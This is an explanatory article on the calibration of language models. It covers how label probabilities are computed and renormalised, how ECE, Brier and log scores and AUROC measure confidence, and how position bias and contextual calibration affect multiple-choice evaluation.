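# Calibration of language models: label probabilities compared with generated text

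## What does it mean for a language model's answers to be calibrated?

A language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions by repeating this computation. A model's answers are calibrated when the probabilities it gives them match how often they are right. For example, if a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct, and the same agreement holds at every other level of probability.

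Calibration matters to anyone who must decide whether to act on a model's answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. One gives its mistakes low confidence, so a user knows which answers to check, while the other gives every answer high confidence, so a user can't use confidence to tell its mistakes from its correct answers.

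### How a model arrives at a probability

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically 50,000 to 200,000 (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given a text, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

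Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use a toy example of a customer-support system with a vocabulary of only four tokens. The logits for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Raising e to each logit gives 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 19.13. Dividing each result by this sum gives the next-token distribution, with probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

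A separate step, called decoding, chooses a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is the order lookup. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in 100 runs it would choose the lookup about 64 times and escalation about 20 times. With either method, the chosen token is added to the text and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. This repeats until the answer ends.

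Users can often set a temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the lookup to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. Temperature does not change the ranking of the four tokens, so greedy decoding produces the same output at both settings. Someone who sees only that output cannot tell which probability the lookup had.

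A language model's probabilities depend on how it was trained. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model usually continues a text rather than answering it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that, given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may go on to ask for the capital of Germany. Developers then train the model further on demonstrations of good responses, on comparisons that show which of two responses people preferred, and on tasks whose results a program can check. The result is a post-trained model, the kind the public uses. Barolo notes that post-training makes the responses people prefer far more probable than the rest. A base model's probabilities are estimates of what comes next in a text. After post-training, they also reflect what earned approval or reward, so they are not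 guaranteed to match how often the model's answers are correct.

### Two ways to read off an answer

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a question with four options, A to D. The evaluator can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters as the next token after the prompt and take the largest, without the model writing anything. (Labels longer than one token need a little more arithmetic.) Alternatively, the evaluator can let the model write freely and then search its text for a letter, or for a phrase that counts as one of the options.

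Evaluators often can't choose between using label probabilities and generated text. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of three-option questions in higher mathematics, compared the probabilities of the options for models with public weights. For closed models, it had to grade generated text because the probabilities weren't available.

Fixed options, such as four letters, also make grading easier, because the evaluator doesn't have to interpret the wording of an answer. With free text, somebody or something has to judge whether "It's Paris" and "Paris" are the same answer. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) observe that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system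 being tested.

### Calibration and accuracy

The usual formal definition comes from work on image and document classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, consider a model that produces an answer together with a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability that the answer is correct. The model is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

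If a model is calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. Because the definition applies to groups of answers, a single answer can't show that 0.8 was a bad number, whether it is right or wrong. This definition covers only the answer the model chose, while a stricter version requires the probability of every option to match how often such options are right.

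Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. A model can be well calibrated without being highly accurate, and vice versa. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence cannot help distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, because it is the same for all of them. A model that is right 95% of the time but always gives a confidence of 0.6 is very accurate but badly calibrated.

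### Measuring the gap

A finite test has too few answers at any exact confidence, such as 0.71, to check the definition directly. Evaluators therefore group answers of similar confidence into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal; points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an early example for language models, using practice questions for the United States medical licensing examination. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers to which its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

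Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is the average confidence of all answers in the bin.

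Suppose a model gives five answers a confidence of 0.8, and all five are right. It gives five more a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is |1.0 − 0.8| = 0.2 in the first group and |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.2 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

The Brier score, introduced by Glenn Brier in a 1950 article in the *Monthly Weather Review*, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The five correct answers at 0.8 contribute 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. At 0.6, the two correct answers contribute 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 and the three wrong ones contribute 3 × 0.6² = 1.08. The total is 1.60, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.16.

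The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. When each answer has a single confidence, one can apply the log score to whether the answer is right, using the probability given to what happened: 0.8 for the five correct answers in the 0.8 group, 0.6 for the two correct answers in the 0.6 group, and 0.4 for the three wrong ones. With natural logarithms, the average is 0.49. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 0.99 confidence scores 4.6, and its score grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1, whereas the Brier score for an answer never exceeds 1.

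AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than calibration. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, seven correct and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. If the correct answer has higher confidence in 15 pairs and the other six are ties, AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so a model could inflate them all by the same amount without changing it.

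### What ECE misses

Now suppose the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.7. Seven of the ten were right, so it would have been perfectly calibrated.

| Confidence given to the same ten answers | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
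| 0.7 for all ten | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The constant forecast has a much lower ECE than the varied forecast, but it doesn't show which answers to trust. The varied forecast picks out five answers that were all correct, and it does better on both the Brier score and the log score. These are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard decomposition of such scores into a calibration term and a refinement term, which is the uncertainty that remains when the forecast is known. The varied forecast's Brier score of 0.16 is made up of 0.04 for calibration and 0.12 for refinement, while the constant forecast's 0.21 is all refinement. ECE measures only calibration, so a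 model can bring it close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy every time.

ECE also depends on the bins. In the example, bins of width 0.1 keep the two groups apart and give an ECE of 0.2. With only two bins, split at 0.5, all ten answers fall into the upper bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so ECE is zero. The model was too cautious on five answers and too confident on the other five, and the errors cancelled. Papers also compute ECE in different ways. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and counted only the probability of the chosen answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used 10 bins and counted the probability of every option. ECE values from papers that use different procedures are therefore not directly comparable.

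Base and post-trained models can be compared fairly within a single study, and the difference in calibration can be large. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took six open-weight models, each in a base and a post-trained version, and read the probabilities of A to D on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, the post-trained versions, in their usual chat format, were more accurate than the base versions (73% against 68%) but far worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.22 against 0.06). In the worst case, the smaller Gemma 3 model, accuracy rose from 49% to 58% while ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had already shown, on part of MMLU, that the base model was highly calibrated and the post-trained version much less so. Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration plots. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine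 more recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

Poor calibration is sometimes easy to repair with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a temperature, as decoding does, but to correct the model's confidence. The evaluator sets aside some questions with known answers, finds the temperature that gives the best log score on them, and applies it to all later predictions. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of an overconfident model. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the options does not change. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut one image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. But a single temperature can only push all confidences in the same direction, so it could not repair the ten answers above, where the 0.8 group needed more confidence and the 0.6 group needed less.

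### The two inputs

All of these measures need a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. When an evaluator compares the probabilities of fixed labels, the probability of the chosen label serves as the confidence, and the answer key determines correctness. This works because a single token stands for the entire response, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains. In free text, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with different probabilities, and none of these is the probability that the model would answer Paris. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) explains that a claim that can be paraphrased in many ways may have a low probability in each wording, even when the claim itself is likely.

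An evaluator who receives only the text has even less to work with, because the probabilities of the strings are missing too. A grader can compare "It's Paris" with the answer key and mark it correct, but the evaluator has to get the confidence from somewhere else.

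## How is a fixed set of candidate labels scored by probability?

Suppose a voice assistant must sort the request "wake me at seven" into one of a fixed list of intents, labeled alarm_set, alarm_query (for questions about existing alarms) and calendar_set. An evaluator can score these labels without having a language model generate any text, by appending each label to the prompt and recording the probability the model assigns to it.

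### From tokens to label probabilities

The prompt might contain an instruction and the user's request, and end with "Intent:". The evaluator appends the first label and runs the model once over the combined text. This run produces a next-token distribution at every position, as Biderman and colleagues explain. The evaluator looks up the probability of each label token given the prompt and the label's earlier tokens, then repeats the process for the other labels.

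Multiplying a label's token probabilities gives its string probability. Programs usually add logarithms instead, because a long product of small numbers can become too small for a computer to represent:

log P(label | prompt) = Σ log P(token i | prompt, tokens 1 to i − 1)

Suppose the model splits each label into two tokens, such as "alarm" and "_set". The numbers might look like this:

| Label | First token | Second token, given the first | String probability | Sum of natural logarithms | Label probability |
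|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm_set | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.75 |
| alarm_query | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | −2.81 | 0.15 |
| calendar_set | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.10 |

The three string probabilities add up to 0.40. The other 0.60 belongs to texts outside the set, such as "set an alarm". Renormalisation divides each string probability by 0.40, which gives the label probabilities in the last column. This doesn't change the order of the labels, so an evaluator measuring only accuracy can skip it. It matters for calibration because it raises the confidence in alarm_set from 0.30 to 0.75.

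The arithmetic also requires that no label is the beginning of another, so that the total stays at or below one. If "alarm" were a fourth label, its string probability of 0.40 would already include the probabilities of alarm_set and alarm_query. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) state this assumption explicitly in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*.

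If every label is a single token, one run of the model is enough, because the distribution after the prompt includes them all. Applying the softmax to the labels' logits alone gives the same result as renormalising their probabilities.

### Scoring a letter or the full text

The evaluator could instead list the intents in the prompt as options A, B and C, and compare the probabilities of the three letters. This is the usual format for multiple-choice questions, but it works badly for some models. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, was a base model, and answering with a letter is an unnatural way to continue a text. Its evaluators got much better results by leaving the options out of the prompt and scoring the full text of each answer as a completion of the question. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating base models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) trace full-text scoring to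 this evaluation. Researchers still use full-text scoring with new base models. For example, *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) uses it on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

Biderman and colleagues show how much the choice between full-text and letter scoring can affect accuracy. GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open base model, got 72.4% of ARC-Easy right with full-text scoring and 26.5% with letters, which is close to chance. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, the stronger Mixtral-8x7B did better with letters, scoring 81.3% compared with 56.7% for full text. A low score on letters may therefore mean that a model can't use the format, even if it has learned the answers. Gu and colleagues point out that full-text scoring never presents the options to the model together, so the model can't interpret one that reads "none of the above".

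Measured accuracy and calibration can also depend on whether a label is scored with the space before it. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" and "D" with a preceding space are separate tokens, and evaluators disagree about which to score. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on 15 models. On MMLU, scoring the letter together with its space raised every model's accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points, which was enough to move Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct at the top of the ranking. On another benchmark, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. Calibration usually improved too, and the ECE of the smaller Gemma 3 base model fell from 0.074 to 0.017. The same choice arises with word labels. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, tested "Yes" and "No" with and without a preceding space, and warn that the choice can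 significantly affect performance.

### When other wordings take probability from a label

A language model answering a multiple-choice question spreads its probability over every possible text, not only the listed options. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Bathtub" would be a good answer and is a much more common word than "whirlpool bath", but it isn't on the list. Any probability the model gives to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath", so a wrong option such as "puddle" may score higher. They call this surface form competition.

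In the alarm example, "set an alarm" means the same as alarm_set. If "set an alarm" receives 0.35 of the 0.60 probability outside the candidate set, the model assigns at least 0.65 to the intent to set an alarm, but the evaluator sees only the 0.30 assigned to the string alarm_set. Ideally, the evaluator would add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each intent before comparing intents, but there are far too many wordings to list.

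Wiegreffe and colleagues found a simple test for whether this could matter. Competition cannot change the model's choice if

1 − (total probability of the labels) < P(top label) − P(second label).

The left side is the total probability outside the set. If it is smaller than the gap between the top two labels, the second label's probability stays below the first's even if all of the outside probability belongs to other wordings of the second label. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 outside the set. Adding all of that to "puddle" brings it to only 0.45.

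The alarm example fails the test because the 0.60 probability outside the set is larger than the gap of 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24. Suppose "check my alarms" has probability 0.35 and "set an alarm" has 0.05. Adding these to the matching labels gives alarm_query 0.41 and alarm_set 0.35, so the choice changes to alarm_query. If the two added probabilities are swapped, alarm_set leads by 0.65 to 0.11 and the original choice was right. Failing the test therefore shows only that an error is possible.

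Even when the missing probability is too small to change which option wins, it can affect the confidence. The two options have a combined probability of 0.90, of which "whirlpool bath" has 0.55. Renormalising over the two options raises that to 0.61. If the missing 0.10 belonged to other words for a puddle, the probability of "whirlpool bath" would stay at 0.55.

One way to get a model to put more probability on the labels is to list them in the prompt and show it a few solved examples. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with six models on three benchmarks. With lettered options and one solved example, the models put nearly all their probability on the answer choices. For the models trained to follow instructions, two solved examples were enough to rule out any effect of competition from other wordings of the answer on at least 95% of questions.

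Higher probability on the answer choices didn't always come with higher accuracy. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the two was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, which had been trained on instructions, but −0.84 for the base model OPT 30B. OPT 30B was most accurate when its prompt contained only the question, which is also when it put the least probability on the choices. This is partly because the two quantities depend on different parts of the prompt. Showing the options without the question raised the probability on them from about 0% to 67%, averaged over models, while accuracy changed by only about six points. Adding the question then raised accuracy by about 12 points and the probability on the options by only three. Models mostly use the list of options to work out what form an answer should take, and they need the question to work out which answer is right.

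### Correcting for length and common wording

Full-text scoring also favours short answers, because each extra token multiplies the string probability by another number no greater than one. Length normalisation divides the sum of the logarithms by the number of tokens, m:

score(label) = (1/m) × Σ log P(token i | prompt, tokens 1 to i − 1)

Raising e to this score gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which *LUMOS* (2026) uses to measure how strongly a model favours an answer. But token counts depend on how a model splits text. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) notes that two models whose probabilities match for every string can still get different scores if they split the strings differently. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of characters or bytes instead avoids this.

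Holtzman and colleagues propose another correction, which compares each label's probability with and without the question. They call it domain-conditional pointwise mutual information:

score(label) = log [ P(label | prompt) / P(label | domain text) ]

The domain text is a short part of the prompt that shows what kind of answer is expected but leaves out the question. For the voice assistant, it could be "Intent:" alone. Suppose that after this word the model gives alarm_set a probability of 0.05, alarm_query 0.03 and calendar_set 0.04. Adding the user's request raises alarm_set to 0.30, which is 6 times its starting probability, doubles alarm_query and leaves calendar_set unchanged. This comparison helps a rare expression such as "whirlpool bath" because its low starting probability no longer counts against it.

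Neither correction works best everywhere. Holtzman and colleagues obtained these accuracies with the largest GPT-3 model, without solved examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | String probability | Length-normalised | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
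| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern across 15 newer base models. For all 15, mutual information gave the best accuracy on OpenBookQA and dividing by characters gave the best accuracy on HellaSwag, so their standard prescribes different corrections for different benchmarks. These corrections are less useful for post-trained models. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that mutual information always helped when the prompt omitted the options, but generally hurt the strongest models, which did best with the options listed. They recommend the correction for base models prompted without options. For instruction-tuned models, they advise against it and recommend including a lettered list of options in the prompt.

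These corrections can improve the ranking by removing effects that have little to do with the question, such as an answer's length or rarity. But the resulting scores are no longer the model's probabilities. In the alarm example, every label has two tokens, so length normalisation takes the square root of each string probability. After renormalisation, the labels have 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 instead of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. A temperature of 2 would give the same result, and the value is 2 only because each label has two tokens. If the labels differed in length, each would in effect have its own temperature.

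The mutual-information ratios of 6, 2 and 1 aren't probabilities, since two of them exceed one. An evaluator can divide them by their total to get 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. But Holtzman and colleagues show that each ratio is proportional to the probability of the question given the answer, so dividing by the total assumes that the three intents were equally likely before the user spoke. If people set alarms far more often than they ask about them, that assumption discards useful information and makes the confidence less accurate.

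### Bias towards letters and positions

Scoring option letters avoids the problem of length and most of the competition from other wordings, but it introduces a bias. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two possible causes. A model may give "A" a higher probability because "A" is a more common token than "D", or it may favour an option because of its place in the list. If A always comes first, moving the correct answer to a different position cannot show which cause is responsible.

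The direction of the bias varies between models. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Llama models tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. On the teaching benchmark, some models avoided D. Accuracy on its original questions, whose correct answers were spread about evenly over the four letters, was very close to the average over all four positions. A benchmark's overall accuracy can therefore look sound even when the bias distorts the probabilities on individual questions. If alarm_set has a probability of 0.75 as option A and 0.60 as option C, the evaluator has to average over several orders to get a probability that doesn't depend on the order of the options.

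In the most recent large comparison, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D. They measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst position, in percentage points. Some prompts asked for an answer directly, and others asked the model to reason step by step first:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with five examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, with five examples |
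|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model was by far the most affected, and reasoning reduced the gap for most models. Li and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering are almost unaffected by the bias. But the bias still occurs in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on questions in Chinese when it was given the reasoning prompt without its extended reasoning mode.

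A small gap in this table is only limited evidence that label probabilities are stable, because Li and colleagues graded the letters that the models wrote. If moving the correct answer from A to C lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still chooses it under greedy decoding, so accuracy stays the same even though confidence falls.

### Contextual calibration

A model can be biased toward certain labels even when the labels are words instead of letters. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied GPT-3 with prompts that contained a few solved examples. The model was biased toward labels that were frequent among the examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. When sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two topics were equally common.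 On a sentiment task, reordering the same four examples could change a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54% to 93%.

Contextual calibration corrects this bias by first measuring it on an input that has no content, such as "N/A". For that input, a fair two-label sentiment prompt should give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each, but in one case GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The method then divides each label's probability on a real input by its probability on the content-free input, so that the labels score equally when the input has no content.

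Suppose that, for the request "N/A", the voice assistant gives alarm_set a probability of 0.50 and the other two labels 0.25 each. Dividing the original label probabilities by these numbers gives 1.5, 0.6 and 0.4, which renormalise to 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16. This closely resembles mutual-information scoring, which also divides by the probabilities the model predicts without the real input.

Zhao and colleagues report that this raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. They note that the method, despite its name, doesn't aim for statistical calibration. It doesn't compare confidence with the share of correct answers, so the new 0.60 for alarm_set isn't necessarily closer to the truth than the old 0.75.

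The method also relies on the empty input being neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a failure on the task of classifying whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, and the model favours the label meaning that the answer is present. The correction then penalises that label on every real question.

In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tested contextual calibration and mutual-information scoring on three newer models (Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2-2B), using two classification tasks that depend only on the examples in the prompt. Neither method improved accuracy by more than one percentage point for any model on either task. On a true-or-false task, contextual calibration lowered accuracy from 69% to 60% for Llama and from 73% to 60% for Qwen. Saglam and Kalogerias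 attribute these drops to overcorrection based on the empty inputs.

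## Why must the probabilities of the labels sum to one?

The raw scores in the alarm example added up to 0.40, and renormalisation raised the total to one. When every question has exactly one correct label, the frequencies with which the labels are correct sum to one, so scores with a different total can't all match them. How strictly this applies depends on the kind of calibration the evaluator wants.

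### Four kinds of calibration

Suppose a question has K candidate labels. Label j has score s_j, and s is the vector of all K scores. Let Y_j be 1 if label j is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let Y be the vector of these outcomes.

The strictest definition covers the whole vector. Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, write it as

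E[Y | s] = s

where E is the average over all questions that receive the same vector. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the field, give the example of a program that identifies species of iris. If it predicts setosa at 70%, versicolor at 10% and virginica at 20%, then the flowers that receive this prediction should consist of the three species in exactly those proportions.

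Classwise calibration takes one label at a time:

P(label j is correct | s_j = p) = p, for every label j and every p.

This groups together all the questions on which label j has the score p, whatever scores the other labels have.

Confidence calibration, the definition that Guo and colleagues use, considers only the label with the highest score:

P(top label is correct | its score = p) = p, for every p.

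This definition pools answers that have the same score, whatever their label. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to 100 answers of A and 100 answers of B, and is right on 90 of the A answers and 70 of the B answers. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the score and meets the definition, although a user should trust its B answers less than its A answers. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes a stricter version that requires the score to match the model's accuracy for each predicted label separately.

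The last definition, P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, is the general one. It concerns a single event, so it doesn't require a set of labels. The confidence can be the score of the top label, a number that the model writes, or the output of a separate program.

A calibrated vector is also calibrated for each class and for the top label. Calibration for each class doesn't guarantee calibration for the top label, as Silva Filho and colleagues show with 40 cases and three labels:

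| Scores for labels 1, 2 and 3 | Number of cases | Cases in which label 1, 2 or 3 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 10 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 10 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 10 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 10 | 2, 7, 1 |

Label 1 has a score of 0.4 in 20 cases and is correct in 3 + 5 = 8 of them, or 40%. Every other score of every label passes the same check. But 0.4 is the highest score only in the top two rows, and there the highest-scoring label is correct in 4 + 3 = 7 of 20 cases, or 35%.

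Evaluators can rarely test the whole vector of probabilities, because few questions receive the same or similar vectors. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* calls this test infeasible with as few as four or five labels. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of questions needed to tell a perfectly calibrated model from a badly calibrated one grows exponentially with the number of labels. Most papers therefore report calibration for the top label, and some report it for each class.

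### Where the total of one comes from

If exactly one label is correct, the outcomes Y_1 to Y_K always add up to one. Adding up the entries on both sides of the whole-vector definition then gives

Σ s_j = Σ E[Y_j | s] = E[Σ Y_j | s] = 1.

A sum of averages equals the average of the sum, so the label probabilities must sum to one on every question, however easy or hard it is.

The same argument covers questions that don't have exactly one correct label. The entries of a calibrated vector add up to the expected number of correct labels. If 20% of the questions that receive a certain vector have no correct label on the list, and the rest have exactly one, its entries should add up to 0.8.

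Classwise calibration requires less. Averaged over all questions, the score of label j must equal the share of questions on which label j is correct. These shares add up to one, so

E[Σ s_j] = Σ P(label j is correct) = 1.

If each label is calibrated, the scores of all the labels must add up to one on average, but the total on a single question can be higher or lower. Suppose label A has a 90% chance of being correct on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, and label B is correct whenever A isn't. A program gives A scores of 0.9 and 0.1 to match those chances, but always gives B a score of 0.5. B is correct on half of all questions, so both labels are calibrated, yet the totals are 1.4 on the first half of the questions and 0.6 on the second.

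Suppose the raw string probabilities of three labels sum to 0.40 on average. They can't be calibrated for every label, because the shares of questions on which each label is correct sum to 1. The average probabilities are therefore too low by a total of 0.60, and the ECE computed separately for each label would average at least 0.20.

The raw score of the top label could still be calibrated by itself. A raw top-label score of 0.30 is calibrated if answers with that score are right 30% of the time, regardless of the other labels' scores.

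### What the scoring rules reward

The log score depends only on the number given to the correct label, so it is only meaningful if the numbers for all the labels must add up to a fixed total. Otherwise, a program could give every label a 1 and get a perfect log score of 0 on every question. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) notes that with more than two possible outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper scoring rule that depends only on the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

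Silva Filho and colleagues explain how a fixed total prevents this. Suppose the true probabilities of three labels are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The expected log score is

−(0.8 × ln s_1 + 0.2 × ln s_2).

Raising either score improves the result, so without a constraint both would go up to 1. If the scores must sum to one, raising s_1 means lowering another score, and the best scores are the true probabilities. The sum must be one because the best scores equal the true probabilities multiplied by that sum. If it were 0.40, the best scores would be 0.32, 0.08 and 0 instead of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.

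The Brier score summed over all labels doesn't need the constraint. If q_j is the true probability of label j, the expected score is

Σ (s_j − q_j)² + Σ q_j(1 − q_j).

The second sum doesn't depend on the scores at all. The first is smallest when each score equals the true probability of its label, so the true vector wins even against vectors with other totals. (This version of the Brier score can reach 2 for a vector that sums to one, because it counts the wrong labels as well as the correct one.) The table compares four vectors when the true probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0:

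| Scores | Total | Expected log score (lower is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.32, 0.08, 0 | 0.4 | 1.42 | 0.56 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

A logarithmic rule can also work without the constraint if it penalizes the scores given to wrong labels. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, discuss a rule whose penalty is −ln s_j for a correct label and −ln(1 − s_j) for a wrong one, so a score of 1 for a wrong label receives an infinite penalty.

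They also prove a theorem about all such rules, extending Bruno de Finetti's work on squared error. Suppose an evaluator applies a proper scoring rule to each label and adds up the results. Then for any vector that doesn't sum to one, some vector that does will score better whichever label is correct. In the alarm example, adding 0.20 to each of the raw scores 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04 gives 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24, which improves the Brier score by 0.12 in all three cases.

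Renormalisation has no such guarantee. It turns the same raw scores into 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. If the top label is correct, the Brier score improves from 0.50 to 0.10, but if the second label is correct, it worsens from 0.98 to 1.30. Dividing by the total preserves the ratios between the scores, so it helps only if those ratios are informative. The theorem shows that some vector with a total of one is better than the raw scores, but the vector it supplies isn't necessarily the closest to the true probabilities.

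### What renormalisation assumes

A label probability is a conditional probability. It is the chance that the model would write a certain label, given that it writes one of the labels in the set:

P(label j | prompt, answer is in the set) = P(label j | prompt) / Σ P(label i | prompt).

Using a label's renormalised probability as a confidence means assuming that the probability outside the label set would be divided among the labels in the same proportions as the probability inside it. The lower the labels' total probability before renormalisation, the more the confidence depends on this assumption.

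Suppose the top label has a renormalised probability of 0.70 on two questions. On the first, the labels' raw probabilities sum to 0.98, so the top label's string probability is 0.686. Even if the remaining 0.02 all belonged to other wordings of the same answer, the model's probability for that answer would be only 0.706. On the second, the raw probabilities sum to 0.001, so the string probability is 0.0007, and the model's probability for the answer could be anywhere from 0.0007 to 0.9997. Renormalisation gives 0.70 in both cases, so a reader who sees only that number can't tell them apart.

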